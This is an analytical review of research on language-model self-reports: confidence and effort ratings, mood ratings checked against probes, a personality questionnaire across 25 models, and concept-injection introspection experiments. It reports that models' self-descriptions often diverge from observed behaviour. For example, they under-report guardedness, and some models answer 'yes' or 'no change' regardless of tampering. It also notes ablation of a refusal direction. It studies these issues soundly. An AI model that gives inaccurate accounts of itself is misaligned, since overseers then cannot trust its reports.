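A Brier score requires probabilities, and nobody had asked for any. The researchers standardised the ratings and treated the results as estimates of the chance of success. To see what this does, suppose a model rates its effort as 3 on half its questions and gets 80% of them right, then rates it as 7 on the other half and gets 40% right. Here are three simple rules for converting those ratings:

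| Rule | Effort 3 | Effort 7 | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (11 − effort) / 10 | 80% | 40% | 0 | 0.04 |
| (10 − effort) / 9 | 78% | 33% | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| (10 − effort) / 10 | 70% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The model's reports are the same in every row, but its calibration error ranges from zero to noticeable depending on the rule used to convert its ratings. No rule is more faithful than the others to what the model said. Resolution stays at 0.04 because it depends only on which questions share a rating. So the researchers' choice of rule partly determines the finding about calibration error, but doesn't affect the finding that effort had the highest resolution, which comes from the models' ratings.

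Ratings that hardly vary can look well calibrated after conversion, like model B's constant 60%. Bhattacharyya and colleagues noticed that pleasantness had a low calibration error because its values stayed near the mean. The same may be partly true of effort. The six main models got between 27% and 52% of the hard questions right, so a rating near the middle of the scale would be closer to their actual accuracy than a confidence of 8 or 9.

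A rating of low effort isn't a prediction of success, so it is odd that the study calls effort ratings "less over-optimistic" than confidence ratings. Even confidence ratings are ambiguous, since 8 out of 10 isn't quite the same as an 80% chance of success.

Calibration has a clear meaning if the conversion from ratings to probabilities is fitted on separate questions, because a low calibration error then shows that the relation between rating and success is stable enough to reuse.

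The ratings can also be tested without probabilities, by checking whether they improve decisions. In a further experiment on the hard tasks, models could decline a question after reflecting on their confidence, effort or ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, 32.2% of its answers were right, rising to 35.2% if it first reflected on confidence and 39.4% if it reflected on effort. Declining at random would have left accuracy at about 28%. Reflecting on effort did not help Llama 3.3 70B, which got 27.0% right, compared with 27.4% without reflection.

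The study also scores the decisions themselves with F1, which combines the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong with the share of the questions it would have got wrong that it declined. Claude's F1 was 0.32 without reflection and 0.59 after reflecting on effort. But a model with Claude's success rate that declined every question would score 0.84, so a higher F1 may only mean a model declined more often.

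### A question that changes the mood it asks about

Ratings of mood are harder to test because they can't be checked against a correct answer. Martorell and Bianchi used probes instead, and found that asking for a rating changes the state the probe measures.

The researchers generated 100 ten-turn conversations for each of eight open models, on topics such as baking sourdough or moving house, with another model playing the user. At every turn, they copied the conversation and added a question to the copy, such as how happy the model was right now on a scale from 0 to 9. The question and answer stayed in the copy, so neither could affect later turns.

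This gave them three readings from the same probe. The first came from the response just before the question, the second from the point where the model began to answer it, and the third from the start of the model's next response in the original conversation, where nobody had asked for a rating. Comparing the second and third shows how the question affected the reading.

| State | Link between rating and probe before the question | Link after the question | Shift caused by the question | Shift caused by asking about length |
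|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.11 | 0.33 | −2.81 | −2.85 |
| Interested | 0.02 | 0.27 | −5.27 | −5.23 |
| Focused | 0.03 | 0.09 | −1.10 | −1.44 |
| Impulsive | 0.03 | 0.09 | +2.96 | +2.74 |

Each link is the number of standard deviations the rating rises when the probe score rises by one standard deviation. The shifts are in standard deviations of the undisturbed probe score. According to the probes, a model became much sadder when asked how happy it was, and also when asked how long its last response had been. Every question told the model to reply with only a number, and that instruction may have caused the shift. A question that allowed an ordinary reply might disturb the state less.

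If the question had only lowered every score by the same amount, the ratings could still be informative, because a listener could correct for the shift, as with the thermometer. But the question also changed which responses scored higher than others. Undisturbed happiness scores at the start of consecutive responses had a correlation of 0.58, while the score after the question had a correlation of only 0.17 with the undisturbed score from the next response. For focus, the correlation fell from 0.57 to zero.

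The rating therefore gives a little information about the model's state while answering, but almost none about the earlier state the tester wanted to measure. Across all models and states, the probe accounted for 8.4% of the variation in ratings within a conversation when read after the question, but 1.0% when read before it. Asking how the model had felt while writing its last response raised the links between the ratings and the earlier state by no more than 0.05.

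In an earlier version of the paper, Martorell and Bianchi found correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 between ratings and probe scores from before the question, using 40 conversations with one small Llama model. In the new version, the links for the same model are only 0.01 to 0.06. They changed the conversations, the way they built the probes and the statistical analysis, so it is hard to say which change mattered most.

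The ratings were also poor at distinguishing one mood from another. The rating was most strongly linked to the probe for the same state in only nine of the 32 combinations of model and state, and random matching would give eight. A model's rating of its own focus was linked slightly more closely to its rating of the user's focus than to its rating of the focus of "the assistant" in the third person. The ratings may reflect a general impression of how the conversation is going.

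Psychologists know this problem from human subjects. Martorell and Bianchi cite research in which asking people to report an emotion changed their bodily response to it. But they also cite a study in which asking a model for its confidence alongside a multiple-choice question barely changed the probabilities of its answers.

### What steering shows about the cause

A weak correlation doesn't rule out a causal link, and steering (pushing the activations towards "happy" or "sad", for example) usually moved the ratings. Martorell and Bianchi applied the steering throughout the conversation, the question and the answer. The rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the opposite direction in two.

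Pushing a network hard in any direction might disturb its answers, so the researchers compared the probe's direction with 20 random directions of the same strength in two Llama models. The probe's direction moved the rating more than all 20 in four of the eight comparisons. In the other four, including happiness in the 3-billion-parameter model, at least some random directions moved the rating more.

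The most revealing test used that model and varied when the push happened. The figures are changes in the rating, in points:

| State | Throughout | Only before the question | From the question onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interested | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focused | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsive | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

For every rating except focus, a push that stopped before the question had almost no effect. The push was strong enough to move the probe score for the preceding response by 9 to 16 times the score's normal spread. The focus rating did change after the earlier push, but not when the researchers applied the push only to the last response before the question.

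Steering throughout shows that these ratings are partly grounded in a state, in Lindsey's sense of depending causally on it, but it doesn't show which part of the exchange that state comes from. The timing test shows that it is mostly the state during the question and answer. Without that test, a researcher could easily have concluded that the model was reporting how it had felt during the conversation.

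### A questionnaire for 25 models

Personality ratings are meant to describe something more lasting than a mood. Earlier researchers gave language models human personality tests and found that the scores predicted behaviour poorly, but perhaps only because human traits are the wrong ones to ask about. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 questions about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. In 240 of them, the model rated from 1 to 5 how much it agreed with a statement, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for."

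Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times, in a new conversation each time. Contreras looked for statements whose ratings rose and fell together and kept 100 of them, which formed five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Trait scores from the first 15 rounds correlated at 0.965 or higher with scores from the last 15. Consistent scores can still be wrong, so he compared them with the models' behaviour.

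To test whether models that describe themselves as, say, more guarded also seem more guarded to people, he collected 2,500 responses to 20 everyday requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the responses on the same five traits. Three language models rated all 2,500, except those from their own developers' models. The average correlation between self-ratings and human ratings was 0.09.

Some mismatches were large. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.9 standard deviations more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 put itself two standard deviations below average on guardedness, while people rated it slightly above average.

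On scales like these, agreeing with one statement can indicate more guardedness and agreeing with another less, so the researcher has to reverse some answers before averaging. In an earlier analysis, Contreras failed to reverse some of these items, and self-rated guardedness appeared to correlate positively with human ratings. The correlation disappeared when he corrected the scoring.

### How unreliable observers limit the correlation

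A low correlation can also come from noise in the human ratings. If observers disagree with each other, even a model with perfect self-knowledge couldn't agree with all of them.

Statisticians describe the noise by a measure's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from real differences between the models. A correlation is the covariance of two measures divided by the product of their standard deviations. Random errors leave the covariance unchanged on average but enlarge the standard deviations. With a reliability of 0.31, for instance, the standard deviation is 1/√0.31, or 1.8 times, what it would be without errors, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor. Allowing for noise on both sides gives

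observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of self-ratings × reliability of human ratings)

Contreras estimated the reliability of the human ratings by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into two random halves and checking how well the halves' averages agreed across models. Contreras then adjusted the result because each half contained fewer ratings than the full set. The square root in the formula is the highest correlation we could expect to observe, so dividing the observed correlation by it estimates the true correlation.

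| Trait | Self-rating and human rating | Reliability of human ratings | Highest possible correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 | 0.55 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

Noise in people's ratings is unlikely to explain the lack of a positive correlation for guardedness. People's ratings of guardedness were the most reliable of the five, and a correlation of up to 0.78 was possible, but the observed correlation was slightly negative. Its 95% interval runs from −0.49 to 0.16, so a useful positive relation is unlikely.

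Verbosity is the exception, because its correlation of 0.40 is 71% of the maximum. The evidence is still thin, because with only 25 models the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Contreras estimates that it would take about 50 models to have an 80% chance of confirming a correlation of this size. The corrected figure of 0.71 is even less certain, since it depends on the estimated reliability. If the reliability were really 0.50, the corrected figure would be 0.57. A separate analysis, in which he treated each of the 20 requests as its own small study, does support the link. Verbosity was the only trait with a dependable positive correlation, averaging 0.22.

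Self-rated verbosity didn't predict how many words a model wrote (correlation 0.12). It correlated somewhat more strongly with how often a model offered to do more (0.35). This fits the questionnaire, whose questions are mostly about preambles, disclaimers and offers rather than length.

### Doubts about the probe and the observers

When a self-rating disagrees with a probe or a human observer, the rating isn't necessarily the one at fault.

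Martorell and Bianchi tested their probes in two ways. They steered pairs of responses in opposite directions and asked another language model which sounded happier, more focused and so on. It chose correctly between 63% and 97% of the time, depending on the model and the state. They also told models to respond, for example, "in the happiest way possible", then deleted the instruction and applied the probe to the response. Responses written for the high end of each scale scored above those written for the low end in all 32 combinations.

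These tests show that the probes detect how happy or focused a response sounds, which may differ from the model's own state. The probes learned from responses that models wrote under instructions to be happy or sad, and the paper cites evidence that emotion probes respond to the feelings of any character in a text. If a model had a mood that didn't affect its tone, the probe could miss it even though the rating reflected it.

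This doubt applies less to the comparison of probe readings before and after the question. A bad probe should weaken the link with the rating at both points, but the same probe had a clearly stronger link after the question. The earlier reading averaged over a whole response while the later one came from a single point, which might have explained the difference. The researchers therefore also took a single-point reading before the question, and its links with the ratings were still only 0.14 for happiness and 0.04 or less for the other states.

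The human raters in the questionnaire study often disagreed about individual responses. Contreras replies that each model's score averages a median of 37 ratings, and that these averages agree with those of the model judges (a mean correlation of 0.51), which wouldn't happen if they were mostly noise. He also compared people's ratings with counts taken directly from the text. Their ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.44 with word count, so the ratings partly reflected how long the responses were. He also counted phrases that signal a refusal, but discarded this measure because people rated models that used more of them as *less* guarded.

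The observers had little opportunity to see guardedness, because most of the 20 requests gave a model no particular reason to be guarded. On the four requests designed to bring out caution, the correlation between self-rated and observed guardedness rose to 0.35, but this could be chance, since there were only six to nine ratings per model.

Whether self-ratings appear accurate can also depend on who checks them. Self-rated responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with model judges' scores but only 0.18 with people's, and the correlation with the model judges remained after controlling for length and formatting. Models may describe themselves and judge others by a shared standard of how a helpful assistant sounds. A developer who checked self-ratings only against another model's scores could therefore accept ratings that people would disagree with.

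One result casts doubt on the self-ratings without relying on any observer. The other 60 questions described a situation and asked the model to choose what it would do. They covered the same 12 kinds of behaviour as the statements, so a model that rates itself as cautious should also choose the cautious options. But the two formats' rankings of the models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07, so they can't both be good guides to how the models differ.

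## Reports of a concept injected into the model's activations

Because the tester injects the concept, they know whether the model is right when it says something was injected, whereas checking a mood rating requires estimating the model's state.

### Lindsey's experiment

Lindsey first needed an activation pattern for each of 50 words, such as "dust", "trumpets" and "poetry". He prompted the model with "Tell me about dust" and recorded its activations just before it began to answer. Those activations reflect much besides dust, such as that someone has made a request. He therefore recorded the activations for the same prompt with each of 100 other words in place of "dust", and subtracted their average. The remainder, called a concept vector, represents roughly what is particular to dust. Adding it to the activations during a conversation makes a model more likely to talk about dust.

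On each trial, the model read that the experimenter could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so half the time. The experimenter then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injected trials, Lindsey added the vector at one of the model's layers, from just before the question until the end of the answer. Control trials used the same text without the added vector.

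Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. A successful answer had to be coherent, claim to detect an injected thought, and name the concept or something close to it. The claim had to come before the name, because a model that has already written "dust" for no reason could infer the injection from its own words. In one failure, the tested model denied detecting anything, began to describe its "typical amphitheaters", and only then said that something was odd. In another, with "ocean" injected, it denied detecting a thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

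Lindsey tried four injection strengths at layers spread through each model, with 50 trials for each combination. Claude Opus 4.1 did best when the concept was injected about two thirds of the way through its layers, succeeding on about 20% of those trials. In 100 control trials, it never claimed to detect an injected thought.

### What a success rate of 20% is worth

With 100 trials of each kind, these rates give the following table:

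| | Concept injected | Nothing injected | Share of these answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as "yes" | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Scored as "no" | 80 | 100 | 56% |

A "yes" is therefore very strong evidence of an injection in this experiment. A "no" is right 100 times out of 180 (56%), little better than the 50% expected without asking the model. The Peirce skill score (hit rate minus false-alarm rate) is 0.20, the same as if the model had answered a fifth of the questions perfectly and said "no" to the rest. The answers provide 0.11 bits of information about whether there was an injection, out of a possible 1 bit.

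However, the two rates measure different things. A success required the model to name the concept, while any claim of detection on a control trial counted as a false alarm. If Opus 4.1 also said "yes" on ten injected trials but named the wrong concept, its hit rate for detection would be 30% and its Peirce score 0.30. The mismatch is more misleading for a model that says "yes" often. Suppose a model claims detection on 40% of all trials, injected or not, and names the right concept on 5% of the injected ones. Lindsey's measure of net performance would be 0.05 − 0.40 = −0.35, although the model's "yes" is unrelated to whether a concept was injected and its Peirce score is zero. It is clearer to score the "yes" against the control trials, and to score the name separately against what the model could have guessed.

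The 20% is also the best result from a search over many settings, and picking the best result tends to overstate the true rate. If ten settings all had a true success rate of 15%, the best of them would reach about 23% on average in 50 trials. With that many trials, the 20% has a 95% interval of about 11% to 33%. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the result, though, because Lindsey got 18% with a slightly different prompt. That prompt invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so the model could mention the injected concept without saying "yes". The 18% therefore also counts against the idea that the model says "yes" only to have a reason to mention the concept.

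### How much 100 control trials can show

With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, because a 3% rate would have a 5% chance of producing none. This hardly matters in the experiment, where half the trials contained an injection. Even at a 3% false-alarm rate, 87% of the "yes" answers would be right.

It matters a great deal if injections are rare. Suppose that someone tampers with one run in every 1,000, and that Opus 4.1 detects a fifth of those cases. In 100,000 runs, there would be 20 correct "yes" answers. The number of wrong ones depends on a rate that 100 controls barely constrain:

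| True false-alarm rate | Chance of no false alarms in 100 controls | False alarms in 100,000 runs | Share of "yes" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 2,997 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 37% | 999 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 100 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 10 | 67% |

To be confident that at least half the "yes" answers would be right, a tester would need about 15,000 control trials with no false alarms.

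Other studies have even fewer controls. Lederman and Mahowald ran 61,575 injected trials on Qwen3-235B and 26,272 on Llama 3.1 405B, but their main comparison used only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. They saw no false alarms, which is compatible with true false-alarm rates of up to about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama. A few thousand extra control trials would have been easy to run and would have improved the estimate of the Peirce score far more than the last few thousand injections did.

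The false-alarm rate depends on the question, so more trials with the same prompt would not establish the rate for other prompts. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it said yes 20% of the time with no injection and 42% of the time with one. The Peirce score is 0.22, about the same as before, but a "yes" is much weaker evidence of an injection. With equal numbers of injected and control trials, 68% of the "yes" answers would be right. If one trial in 1,000 were injected, only 0.2% would be. Only two of the 50 answers on injected trials suggested that the model had noticed the concept itself.

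Ordinary use also differs from an experiment in which the model has been told to expect an injection half the time. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which extends the method to models that also read images, includes a prompt stating that most trials are controls. A separate question about what is in the picture tests whether the model confuses an injected concept with something it was shown.

### How training separates "yes" from "no"

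In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, studied where models' ability to report injected concepts comes from. They used open models whose developers had released versions from different stages of training, and they scored detecting a concept separately from naming it.

The base version of Gemma 3 27B, trained only to continue text, claimed detection on 42% of control trials and on 40% to 42% of injected trials, except at the highest strength, so its "yes" was uninformative. After further training as an assistant, the model claimed detection on about 39% of injected trials and on none of the controls. Lindsey had seen similar results in Claude base models, which often gave false alarms and none of which had a net score above zero.

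OLMo 3.1 32B shows which stage of training makes the difference. Its developers first trained it to imitate example answers. They then used direct preference optimisation, which presents pairs of answers and trains the model to favour the better one in each. Macar and colleagues also trained the imitation-stage model themselves in several ways:

| Version of OLMo | Peirce score for detection |
|---|---|
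| After imitation training | −0.115 |
| After the developers' preference training | 0.098 |
| After the researchers' preference training | 0.144 |
| Same, with the preferences shuffled | 0.006 |
| Same, with the preferences reversed | −0.218 |
| After more imitation, using only the preferred answers | −0.135 |

Learning to prefer one answer over another seems to matter more than the subject of the answers, since no single category of training data was necessary.

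The negative scores mean that the model said "yes" more often when nothing had been injected, so its answers would be informative if reversed. This need not involve self-knowledge, because a strong injection may garble some answers, and a model that usually says "yes" would then say it less often. Either way, preference training changed both the direction and the strength of the relation between the injection and the model's answers.

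Training can also make a model less likely to report what it detects. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests. At a lower injection strength, Gemma's hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false-alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. The Peirce score rose from 0.11 to 0.57, but removing the direction may only have made the model more likely to report what it could already detect. In the bell-curve model from signal detection theory, the new rates give a d-prime of 1.8. A model with the same d-prime and the original hit rate of 10.8% would have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.1%, which would be hard to distinguish from zero.

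Adding a single learned vector to the activations on every trial did better, raising detection by 75 percentage points on concepts that weren't used to train it without causing false alarms. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Rivera and Africa instead retrained models to detect injections. Macar and colleagues cite the paper's best results as 95.5% detection and 71.2% naming with no false alarms. Rivera and Africa graded answers mainly by matching phrases such as "I detect". They also used a language model as a second judge, but told it whether there had been an injection. This may have biased it towards reading ambiguous answers in the tested model's favour, so the phrase matching is the safer measure.

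Training affects these reports so much that results may not carry over from one model to its successor. The Claude, Gemma, OLMo, Llama and Qwen models in the experiments described here date from 2024 and 2025, and current models could do much better or worse.

### Does an injection simply push models toward "yes"?

Control trials without an injection can't rule out the possibility that adding any strong vector makes a model more likely to say "yes" to every question. If so, the model's answers would differ between injected and control trials even though they didn't depend on what was asked.

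Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. They injected a concept while the model read a sentence, asked whether it had detected an injected thought there, and measured the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no". Without an injection, this was −3.96, which corresponds to a "yes" about 2% of the time. In the strongest case, injection raised it by 3.19. When they asked the injected model questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, the shift toward "yes" was 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and were almost equal in size.

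After correcting for the model's usual preference for "no", Hahami and colleagues measured 97.3% detection accuracy in that strongest case. This corrected figure doesn't show how the model would actually have answered. The average shift from −3.96 to −0.77 raises the probability of a "yes" to only about 32%. The high accuracy shows that an injection reliably moves the model's answer, but the results on unrelated questions show that this effect isn't specific to detecting injections.

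*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same correlation of 0.999 in the same model but draws the opposite conclusion. Its control question was whether 1 + 1 = 3, and the paper takes the result as confirmation that the model's "yes" reflects sensitivity to the injection. The correlation can't support that, because it means only that the detection and control answers shifted in proportion, as they would if injection pushed every answer toward "yes". The paper also reports that the control signal averaged about zero, which would help its case if the detection answers moved substantially while the control answers hardly moved.

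Lindsey had already run a similar control. He injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", such as whether it was human or whether most spiders have six legs. The rate of "yes" answers didn't increase. This seems to contradict Hahami and colleagues, but it may partly reflect a difference in measurement. Lindsey counted answers, and a question with an obvious answer can absorb a large push without any visible effect. Here is what adding 3 to the logarithm of the odds does to questions with different starting points:

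| Probability of "yes" before the push | After the push |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 50% | 95% |

Injecting a concept might change a model's uncertain answer about whether it has an injected thought, but it wouldn't change a nearly certain answer, such as that the model isn't human. The best control questions are therefore ones the model could easily answer either way.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used such questions with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They also removed the vector before asking anything. A model stores intermediate results for text it has already read, and only those stored results carried any trace of the injection. With a prompt that included an explanation of how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability of a "yes" rose from 0.8% without an injection to 39.9% with one. They compared this with the shifts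 on four kinds of control question:

| Question | Largest shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Whether a concept was injected | 39.1 |
| Facts with an obvious "yes" or "no" | less than 0.2 |
| Matters of taste, such as pineapple on pizza | 8.0 |
| Questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids | 25.8 |

The questions about matters of taste provide the most persuasive comparison. Going from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 82. If the injection had done the same to a question balanced at 50%, "yes" would have risen to nearly 99%, a shift of 49 points instead of the observed 8. This calculation is rough, because it uses averages and the model may have strongly favored one answer to some of these questions, but a uniform push toward "yes" still doesn't fit the data. However, with some prompts, answers to the confusing questions shifted more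 than answers to the question about the injection, so part of the effect may come from injection making the model less certain of its answers.

Another test is to reverse the vectors, since a vector that worked only because it pointed toward "yes" should point toward "no" when reversed. Lindsey found that subtracting concept vectors led Opus 4.1 to claim detection about as well as adding them did. Macar and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma detected fairly often and injected the difference between their vectors in each direction. In 23% of pairs, both directions led Gemma to claim detection.

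They also traced the mechanism. Some components of the network promote a "no" by default, and injections in many different directions can switch them off. Resetting those components to their normal values during injected trials cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The mechanism is therefore more complex than a push toward "yes". But many of the same components also respond to text in or just before ordinary negative answers to questions, so it isn't clear that the mechanism is used only for reports about the model's own state.

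Lederman and Mahowald tested control questions that resemble the question about injection much more closely. Injected models rarely changed their answers to unrelated questions, though Qwen said "yes" 22.7% of the time when asked whether it had a special interest in fruits. They then kept the wording of the experiment, including the statement that half the trials were controls, and replaced only what the model had to detect. At one layer and strength, the injected model said that it had hands it could feel 29% of the time, and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind 16% of the time. At many layers, it reported an injection in another model, about which it had no evidence, as often as in itself.

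They concentrated on layers where claims about itself were clearly more common. At the layer where Qwen reported an injected thought most often, it did so on 54% of coherent trials, averaged over strengths. If the answers about hands show how often an injected model accepts any strange claim phrased this way, then only about 25 of those 54 percentage points are specific to injected thoughts. That is a much smaller effect than the full 54 points implied by a comparison with uninjected trials, which had no false alarms.

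In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald interpreted the gap between a model's reports about itself and its reports about another model as evidence of "direct access" to its own state. They withdrew that interpretation after finding that the prompt about another model was also longer. When Qwen received an equally long prompt about itself, its claims of detection fell to a similar level. A shorter prompt about another model left a gap in many cases, but the results varied so much with the wording that Lederman and Mahowald no longer considered the gap strong evidence.

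### Asking where instead of whether

Hahami and colleagues avoided the dispute by asking a question that a general push toward "yes" couldn't help the model answer. They showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept while it processed one of them, and asked which one. They did this for each of the ten sentences in turn to cancel any preference for, say, the first. In the best setting, the model picked the right sentence 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they injected concepts at different strengths into two sentences, it identified the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

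Although the model's "yes" answers carried no information specific to injections, its answers about which of ten sentences had received the injection could be very informative. If its errors were spread evenly over the other nine sentences, an accuracy of 88% would correspond to 2.4 bits of information out of a possible 3.3. The model could locate injections only when they were made in the first few of its 32 layers. By layer 11, accuracy had fallen to chance or below.

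The model had to choose a sentence, and the researchers began its answer with a statement that it had detected an injected thought. The test therefore can't show whether the model would have noticed an injection on its own.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, added a way out. Their models saw ten labelled words and had to give the label of the injected one or answer "none". The results varied widely with the labels:

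| Model | Labels | Right position, when injected | Any position, when not injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Digits in order | 84% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Number words, shuffled | 39% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Digits in order | 72% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Digits, shuffled | 36% | 87% |
| Qwen3 4B | Digits in order | 48% | 3% |
| Qwen3 4B | Number words, shuffled | 58% | 27% |

With shuffled digits, Llama reported an injection in 26 of the 30 uninjected trials. When there was an injection, it identified the right position 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among ten positions. Its reports therefore gave some information about where an injection was, but were almost useless for deciding whether there was one. Zou and colleagues found that one small group of components affected whether the model reported any position, and another helped select which position it reported.

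The success rates are probably higher than they would be for concepts in general, because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that each model had located best in preliminary trials. Each false-alarm rate is based on only 30 cases. The last two columns describe different events, as in Lindsey's scoring, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give a Peirce score.

### Detecting an injection without knowing what it was

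Naming the injected concept may require less self-knowledge than detecting the injection, although it looks more impressive. Once the model has said that it detects a thought, the injection itself can lead it to produce the word for the concept. But nothing in the vector for "bread" corresponds to the idea of having been injected.

Lederman and Mahowald measured how often a model claimed to detect an injected concept separately from how often it named the concept correctly. Across the layers they tried, Qwen claimed to detect one in 4% to 54% of coherent trials but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. The grading prompt allowed very loose matches, such as "hamburger" for "food".

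First, they replaced the model's initial "Ok" with the name of the concept they were about to inject. If this strange reply had led Qwen to report an injection, Qwen should also have reported one on the control trials, but it never did. On injected trials, the hint raised the rate of naming the concept by up to 18 percentage points and the rate of detection by up to 11.

In another test, they stopped the injection at the end of the question, so that it no longer directly affected the words of the answer. Detection hardly changed, but when the injection was at the middle and later layers, Qwen mentioned the injected concept much less often. The timing of its guesses also suggests that injecting during the answer helped it name the concept, perhaps by gradually overcoming a default guess. Wrong guesses, usually "apple", came about 12 words into the answer. Right ones came after about 15 words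 when the injection was at an early layer and about 43 when it was at a later one.

They conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and then guess. The default guess, "apple", seems to be a word the model tends to produce anyway, at least in Qwen, which answers "apple" to "Name a word" with a probability of 97%. This doesn't explain Llama, which almost never gives that answer, though its most common wrong guess was also "apple".

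Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their model's answers carried more information about the injected concept. They gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one, so the injection could not produce the right answer just by making the model more likely to say the concept's name. The answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17, when the prompt included the explanatory document, and 1.66 bits with the best of 24 prompts. The model identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread".

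The researchers read these figures from the activations at layer 62 of 64, not from the model's self-reports, and the information declined before it reached the model's answer. Lederman and Mahowald object that such a readout shows only that the effects of the injection persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

Both teams also found signs of detection inside the models on trials where Qwen and Llama output "no". The middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times as much as in control trials, before later layers suppressed it.

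### What a "yes" is evidence of

An injection makes a model's internal state unusual, but an odd prompt can do that too. In Lindsey's experiment, the only unusual trials were the injected ones, so we can't tell from a "yes" whether the model detected the injection itself or only that its state was unusual. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they injected nothing but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept.

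Lindsey's result held for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B on ordinary trials. Both models reported a fair number of the injections and very rarely reported one when there was none. But they also often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had changed. When Singh and colleagues added a separate answer for manipulation through the prompt, neither model could reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. Llama tended to report an injection, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

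Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an anomaly can be introspection, provided that the report depends on an internal change and isn't a direct translation of that change into words. That may be right as a definition, but the result still affects which trials belong among the controls for someone relying on the report. A report triggered by an obsessive prompt is a hit if they want to know whether anything odd is going on, but a false alarm if they want to know whether somebody has tampered with the activations, and strange prompts are far more common than tampering.

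The prompt can also determine whether a "yes" is informative. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested four ways of describing the injection with each of six kinds of background text. They scored each combination by averaging the share of injected trials and the share of control trials that the model got right, so guessing would score 50%. When the prompt correctly described the injection, their main model scored between 42% and 70%, depending on the background text. It did best, at 84%, when meaningless filler was followed by a vague question about whether any concept seemed "particularly salient". The document about introspection that helped this model lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 75% to 38%, which is a fall in the Peirce score from 0.50 to −0.24. Llama's answers had been informative, but with the document they would mislead anyone who took them at face value.

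## Eight open-weight models asked whether their computation was altered

In a concept-injection experiment, a model can be marked correct for detecting only that something has gone wrong or, in some versions, that its own answer reads oddly. Ferrara designed the August 2026 study *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* to rule out both. In that study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always answered "no change" and Mistral-7B-Instruct nearly always reported a change.

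Each trial uses a question from an ordinary benchmark, such as a school arithmetic problem. While the model processes the question, Ferrara changes the activations at one place in the network by zeroing them, scaling them, adding noise or substituting a different pattern. He then asks the model whether its computation changed and how confident it is in its answer. The changes don't correspond to a concept, such as "dust", that the model could name. The eight models come from seven families and have between 0.5 billion and 15 billion parameters. In the main tests, he alters layer 16 and asks about the change before the model has written anything.

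### What a report has to beat

Some models answer yes whether or not their computation was altered. To detect this, Ferrara paired altered runs with sham runs, in which he asked the same question but altered nothing. He completed the full comparison.

Ferrara also tested whether a model detects the particular alteration or just any disturbance, using random patterns for comparison. Earlier studies usually matched random patterns to the real alteration by size, but a random pattern tends to point in a direction the network hardly uses, so it changes the output less than a meaningful pattern of the same size. Ferrara instead tried to adjust the random pattern so that it shifted the model's next-word probabilities as far as the real alteration did. He achieved this only for Qwen2.5-7B, where the shifts were 0.231 and 0.234 on a standard measure of distance between distributions. Mistral's random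 pattern shifted the probabilities about 40% too far (0.080 against 0.057), and for the other six models he matched only the size.

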